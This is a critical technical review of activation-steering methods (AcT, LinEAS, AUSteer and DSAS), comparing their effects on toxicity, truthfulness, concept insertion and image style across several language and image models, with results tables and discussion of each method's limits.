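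Linear-AcT reduced the variety of the text less than the mean shift or ITI-c did. Rodríguez and colleagues scored how much the continuations resembled one another, so lower scores mean more varied text. The unchanged model scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, the mean shift 0.140 and ITI-c 0.144. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, but they are small.

### Concepts and truthfulness

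The benefit of matching the spread is clearer when adding a concept. For each of seven concepts, including *football*, *cloud* and *flower*, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences containing the concept as the target and 700 others as the source. They generated 500 sentences with Gemma2-2B at each steering strength, λ, and used a second model to check whether the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often near λ = 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent and the concept appeared less often.

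Continuations of "Once upon a time" show the gradual effect for *football*. At λ = 0 the model wrote about an old man collecting mushrooms in a forest, at 0.5 about a woman who played soccer with her friends on Saturdays, and at 1 about the history of watching football.

The mean shift peaked at about λ = 2.5, well past the point where the averages match. At λ ≈ 5, ITI-c reached about the same presence and perplexity as Linear-AcT, but that was not ITI-c's best setting for toxicity on either model. So Linear-AcT's advantage here is that the user knows the right strength beforehand, though a user willing to search for it could get similar results from ITI-c.

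Rodríguez and colleagues also tried to make models more truthful, using TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They counted how often a model gave the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| AurA | 21.20% | 25.34% |
| ITI-c | 24.53% | 30.11% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 32.88% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 33.22% |

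Linear-AcT gained about 5 percentage points on Gemma2-2B and 8 on Llama3-8B, and lost 1.6 and 0.6 points on MMLU. Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly give the gains as "4.9x and 7.5x" in a web summary. AurA brought no useful improvement. Linear-AcT beat the mean shift by about 0.9 points on Gemma2-2B, but its lead on Llama3-8B is within the variation between runs.

These figures come from the best type of layer for each method. AcT did best on all the normalisation layers together. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reached only 21.7% to 22.5% with any other type of layer, while ITI-c stayed between 23.2% and 24.5% across all types. Rodríguez and colleagues tuned ITI-c's strength for each type and left AcT at λ = 1, so the comparison isn't quite even. But they present AcT as robust to the choice of layer, and its truthfulness results depended on that choice.

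### Images

Because AcT only needs lists of activations, it also works on text-to-image models, and Rodríguez and colleagues applied it to SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. To induce a style, they used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with tags for a style such as anime, watercolour or cyberpunk as the target. At λ = 1 on SDXL, the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the intended style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Intermediate values of λ gave intermediate amounts of style, which is hard to achieve by rewording a prompt.

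The other test concerned a well-known failure of image models, which tend to draw a pink elephant when asked for a plate of food without one. The researchers used captions that mentioned a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla as the source and the plain captions as the target. They then prompted the models for images without the animal. AcT removed the animals while keeping more of the rest of the picture than ITI-c, which removed them only at strengths that destroyed the image.

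AurA produced noisy images, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. The mean shift did not have this problem. For style, it also worked best at λ = 1 on both models, and the main argument for using Linear-AcT instead is that its example images better preserve the content of the prompt.

### A test by another group

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested AcT on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must include a given concept in its answer while following an instruction. A judge model scores concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 2 each. The three scores are combined using their harmonic mean, so a low score on any of them sharply reduces the result.

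| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| AcT, one layer | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Mean shift | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

AcT again did about as well as a mean shift on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better on both. Jin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 1.025 and 1.185, so they had little reason to make AcT perform as well as it could. The benchmark is also stricter than the AcT paper's own test, where a sentence about football counted as a success even if it answered no question. Even so, these results make it hard to recommend AcT for adding concepts to a chat model that a user can prompt.

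### One unit at a time

Part of the explanation may be that AcT matches each unit's distribution separately. Suppose a pair of units takes the values (0, 0) and (1, 1) on source sentences, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on target sentences. The units rise and fall together in the source but move in opposite directions in the target, so later layers receive quite different inputs. But each unit on its own takes the values 0 and 1 in both sets, so AcT would set ω = 1 and β = 0 for both units and change nothing.

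A map that mixes units solves this problem. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), a study of image models, notes that Linear-AcT can stretch activations but not rotate them, and compares it with a map that uses a full weight matrix. *SAKE* (2025) uses such a matrix, also derived from optimal transport, to edit facts that a language model has learned.

For one layer of Gemma2-2B, a full matrix has 2,304 × 2,304, or about 5.3 million, entries, whereas AcT stores 4,608 numbers. A few hundred sentences can't determine how 2,304 units vary together without further assumptions. Rodríguez and colleagues said they treated units separately because of data and memory requirements, and they named joint distributions as future work. Their next method, *LinEAS* (2025), still compares distributions one unit at a time, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) starts from the same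 sorted lists.

### Do steered activations stay natural?

Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to keep activations close to those the model normally produces. Work from 2026 suggests that this is harder than matching each unit's values.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could put a model in the state that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, and each yields one exact list of activations at a given layer and token. Because the space of possible activations is continuous, the researchers could prove that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a list that no prompt yields. The proof covers added vectors, including the mean shift, but not maps that also rescale, though rescaling seems hardly more likely to produce a match.

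An exact match is a strict standard, since a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as a miss. The experiments by Mishra and colleagues are more informative. On three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they tested an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, where no token came close to matching. The nearest prompt was usually the original, which produced unsteered text. They did not test AcT, so how close its maps come to natural states is still unknown.

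AcT can also go wrong at intermediate strengths. As λ goes from 0 to 1, it moves each list of activations along a straight line. If natural activations lie on a curved surface, the halfway point can fall off it even when both ends are on it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports this effect on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curved surface gave outputs close to the model's natural ones, and straight-line steering did not. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a model's estimate of a bell curve from an average of 300 towards 700. By the time the average passed 500, the predicted curve had become much too wide. Both examples involve numbers or ordered categories, where a curved arrangement is easy to find, and straight-line steering may cause fewer problems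 for toxicity or artistic style.

AcT also uses the same ω and β for every token of every prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods do not reproduce what happens inside a model when a prompt asks for the same behaviour. Varying the strength from token to token brought steering closer to prompting and improved the results.

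## Learning where and when to intervene

With AcT, the user has to choose which layers to steer, and the maps then act on every unit in those layers and on every token. Two later methods from the same group learn these choices from examples. LinEAS learns where in the network to intervene, and DSAS learns which tokens to intervene on.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) in a March preprint, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, and renamed the paper *LinEAS* for NeurIPS.

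### Training the maps together

Like AcT, LinEAS gives each unit a map of the form ωa + β. AcT fits these maps layer by layer, but LinEAS trains them all at once to reduce the total mismatch between source and target activations across the steered layers.

The mismatch for one unit is a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of moving one list of values onto another. To compute it, sort both lists, pair the values by rank and average the squared differences:

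W² = (1/n) Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)²,

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest source and target values. In the AcT example, the source values were 1, 2, 3 and the target values 0, 0.5, 1. The differences are 1, 1.5 and 2, so W² is 7.25/3, or about 2.42. A mean shift brings it down to 0.17 and the AcT map to 0.

During training, the source sentences pass through the model with the maps in place, and the target sentences pass through the unmodified model. The training loss is the sum of W² over all units in all steered layers. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each ω and β would affect this loss, including through later layers. Training then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

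For a single layer, this would gain little, because AcT's least-squares fit already gives the lowest W² of any straight-line map that keeps the values in order. The advantage has to come from training the layers together. In principle, joint training can help with the pair of units that AcT leaves unchanged, with source values (0, 0) and (1, 1) and target values (0, 1) and (1, 0). A later unit that adds the two would receive 0 and 2 from the source but 1 and 1 from the target. That mismatch counts towards the total, and flipping one of the two units (ω = −1, β = 1) would remove it.

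### Toxicity with 32 sentences

Training for the main test used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw and ran for 1,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, as reported in the preprint. The last column is a deliberately strong comparison, for which Rodríguez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to each model, with the reward coming from the same classifier that scored the test.

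| Model | Unchanged | ITI-c | AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.87% | 1.50% | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00% | 1.17% | 1.60% | 0.73% | 0.83% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.83% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 1.97% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.97% | 2.25% | 1.88% | 1.30% |

LinEAS's clearest gain over AcT is on Gemma2-2B, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 5.5. On Qwen-1.5B its lead is within the variation between runs, and on DeepSeek-7B it has no lead. Results were similar on a harder set of prompts, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). LinEAS had roughly half AcT's toxicity on Gemma2-2B (4.02% against 7.76%) but did slightly worse than AcT on DeepSeek-7B. Reinforcement learning beat both methods on TET for all four models.

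Other factors explain some of LinEAS's gain on Gemma2-2B. Each method used the type of layer that suited it best, and on this model LinEAS steered twice as many units as AcT. LinEAS also raised perplexity by 0.67, while AcT left it unchanged. In its own paper, AcT had reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B by a factor of 7.5 when given several hundred sentences. LinEAS's main advantage may therefore be that it needs few examples. AcT's sensitivity to the choice of layer had also been one of its weak points, and LinEAS was much less sensitive.

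The Gemma2-2B figures are the same in the conference version of *LinEAS*. Those for Qwen-7B changed, with LinEAS still ahead of AcT.

LinEAS takes longer to train than AcT. With 32 sentences, it took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for AcT and 5,940 for reinforcement learning. Nine minutes is reasonable for a map that a developer trains once, but the total time becomes large for someone who wants to try hundreds of concepts.

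### How neuron selection came back

The toxicity table comes from maps that changed practically every unit in the steered layers. Rodríguez and colleagues then added a penalty to the training total:

penalty = γ Σ (|ω − 1| + |β|).

A unit with ω = 1 and β = 0 keeps its original activation and adds no penalty. After every training step, the algorithm moves each ω towards 1 and each β towards 0 by a small fixed amount, without overshooting. If the amount is 0.01, an ω of 1.2 becomes 1.19 and an ω of 1.005 becomes exactly 1. A unit's map stays in use only if it keeps reducing the mismatch by enough to make up for the penalty. A second penalty term treats all the maps in a layer as a group and can switch them all off.

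On Qwen-7B, the researchers raised γ until only about 1% of the units, roughly 1,000 out of 100,000, still had a map. Toxicity stayed about as low as when all units had one. Perplexity and MMLU improved, as one would expect if most of the other changes had been unnecessary. Training for 100 steps had little effect on toxicity, and training for 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model.

As in 2022, a small set of neurons is enough, but the units are chosen for a different reason. The expert search ranked each unit by how well it detected the concept on its own, whereas LinEAS keeps a unit if changing it together with the others brings the whole network closer to the target. Penalties of this kind often keep one of several similar units and discard the rest, even if those are good detectors too. A unit outside the selected 1% may therefore still be involved in toxicity.

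The choice of layers seems less arbitrary. Rodríguez and colleagues trained maps on Gemma2-2B for five concepts (*day*, *night*, *elephant*, *football* and *fishing*). With a strong group penalty, training selected mostly the same few layers for all five.

### Two concepts at once

They used the same five concepts to test whether separately trained maps can work together. For each concept, they trained a map on 50 sentences containing it and 50 generic ones. They then applied two maps in a row to every activation, had the model continue "Once upon a time" 200 times, and asked a second model which concepts appeared.

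| Method | One map: its concept appears | Two maps: a given concept appears | Two maps: both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcT | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 (no penalty) | about 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Asking in the prompt | | 0.39 | 0.17 |

AcT was better at adding a single concept, but two AcT maps together nearly always failed. Each AcT map is designed for ordinary activations, but the second one receives values that the first has already changed. The researchers expected sparse maps to combine more easily because they disturb less of the model. Sparsity helped only a little, since LinEAS produced both concepts with a probability of 0.16 even without a sparsity penalty. Most of the gain over AcT must therefore come from training the layers together. Even the best version failed four times out of five, and its lead over a plain prompt is small.

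For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used DMD2, a model that generates an image in a single step, and trained maps for styles such as anime and watercolour. The methods scored almost the same on an automatic measure of style (0.30 for LinEAS, 0.29 for AcT), but ten people who judged 100 sets of images preferred LinEAS in 63.3% of cases, AcT in 24.4% and ITI-c in 12.4%. The paper used 1,000 training steps, but according to the instructions published with the *LinEAS* code, 50 are enough for most image styles.

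### Other ways of choosing what to steer

Feng, Li and colleagues in Singapore returned to ranking single units with AUSteer, a method presented in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (ICLR 2026). It starts from matched pairs of a good and a bad answer. For each unit, it measures the share of pairs in which the good answer produces the higher activation and the share in which the bad one does. The larger share is the unit's score. AUSteer then ranks units across the whole network and steers at most 100 of them.

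This score is similar to AUROC, but it compares each positive example only with its own partner. The unit from the first worked example responded with 5 and 2 to positive sentences and with 4 and 1 to negative ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. If 5 is paired with 4, and 2 with 1, the positive sentence gets the higher response in both pairs, so the score is 1. Unlike the expert search, AUSteer also accepts units that respond less when the wanted behaviour is present.

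AUSteer steers a unit by multiplying its activation by 1 + γ, where γ is the unit's score times an overall strength, and is negative if the unit is usually higher on bad answers. This extends AurA's scaling to amplify units as well as damp them, but it has the same problem: scaling moves activations relative to zero, which can be the wrong direction. Suppose a unit is at −1 on good answers and −4 on bad ones. AUSteer amplifies it because it is higher on good answers. With γ = 0.5, the values become −1.5 and −6, both shifted in the direction of the bad answers.

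Feng and colleagues argue for steering single units with an experiment on Llama 2 7B, which answered yes-or-no questions with 70.5% accuracy. The better of two existing methods raised this to 73.7% by steering all 128 dimensions of one attention head. Steering a single dimension raised it to 74.5%, and steering four helpful dimensions together raised it further. Adding two harmful ones undid part of the gain. The single dimension was the best of about 32 that they tried, so its small lead may be partly luck. The harmful dimensions are stronger evidence, because they show that steering a whole block can include changes that work against the goal. In tests on reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing, their method, AUSteer, did better than methods that steer hundreds or thousands of activations.

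Rodríguez and Suau have also begun to study alternatives to steering raw neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which they wrote with colleagues, steers features learned by a sparse autoencoder and uses AcT and a mean shift as baselines.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

DSAS adds a gate that sets the steering strength for each token, so that an insult is steered more strongly than a recipe. It works with any steering method that changes activations, because it doesn't change the method's own map from old activations to new ones.

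The gate needs a third set of examples, the control set, which contains text that steering should not change. When the target is broad, such as all non-toxic text, the control set can contain the same kind of text. A narrow target needs a different control set. If the target consists of refusals, for example, the control set has to contain ordinary text, or the model may learn to refuse everything.

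For each steered layer, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of each sentence and train a logistic classifier to tell source sentences from control sentences. With 32 sentences in each set and thousands of units in a layer, a classifier could separate the two perfectly by chance. They therefore first reduce each average to five numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. While the model runs, the classifier gives every token a score h between 0 and 1, and the layer passes on

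(1 − h)t + hT(t),

where t is the token's list of activations and T(t) is what the steering method would turn it into. If the map sends a value of 3 to 1, a token with h = 0.9 ends up at 1.2 and a token with h = 0.1 at 2.8. The extra computation is very small.

AurA sets its intervention strength once for each unit. DSAS combines all the units in a layer into one detector and applies it at every token.

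### What the gate adds

Stronger steering removes more toxicity but does more damage to a model's abilities, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested every method at a range of strengths and compared the results across that range. At a given level of toxicity, the models kept more of their abilities with DSAS. The table shows one point from that range, the lowest toxicity on TET with perplexity at most 5% higher and MMLU at most 3% lower than in the unmodified model.

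| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| Mean shift | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| Mean shift with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| ITI | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79% | 3.17% | 13.84% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a simple mean shift with DSAS reached 9.79% toxicity, compared with 12.80% for LinEAS with DSAS. Even without DSAS, the mean shift did better than LinEAS on the two larger models. In the LinEAS preprint, a mean shift on all layers had ruined the models, but it ran there at a fixed strength of 1, whereas here the researchers could turn it down. LinEAS may have been at a disadvantage this time, with 150 training steps instead of 1,000 and attention layers instead of the normalisation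 layers where it had worked best. Still, much of its earlier lead over the mean shift seems to have depended on that fixed strength.

CAST, a rival method that also steers selectively, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to intervene. It reached 11.13% on Qwen 2.5 7B, also better than LinEAS with DSAS, but a weaker 14.07% on Gemma 2 2B.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and the LinEAS maps together. Without a penalty, this training pushes every score towards 1, because nothing rewards leaving text unchanged, so they penalized any change to the control sentences' activations. The best joint version reduced toxicity on Gemma 2 2B to 0.91%, but on the two Qwen models it did no better than a gate trained separately.

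A test of the gate's effect on the text used bananas in place of toxic language. The source sentences were about bananas, the target sentences were refusals, and the control sentences had the same structure but other subjects. Given an opening about an old man in a forest, the model drifted to an ancient Chinese text with LinEAS alone, but kept writing about the old man with LinEAS and DSAS. Given an opening about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with LinEAS and DSAS wrote about apples and pears, but did not produce a refusal like those in the target sentences.

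The gate assumes that a flat boundary in activation space can separate source text from control text. If the boundary is more complicated, a linear classifier will miss the difference. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest a nonlinear classifier for such cases but have not shown that it works. They consider DSAS somewhat safe when it fails, because a classifier that has learned nothing gives scores near 0.5 and the model falls back to ordinary steering. But this steers all text at about half strength, including the harmless text that the gate was meant to leave alone. As an alternative, they suggest skipping any layer whose classifier falls below a chosen accuracy. They did this for bananas, with a 75% cut-off, but found no benefit for toxicity.
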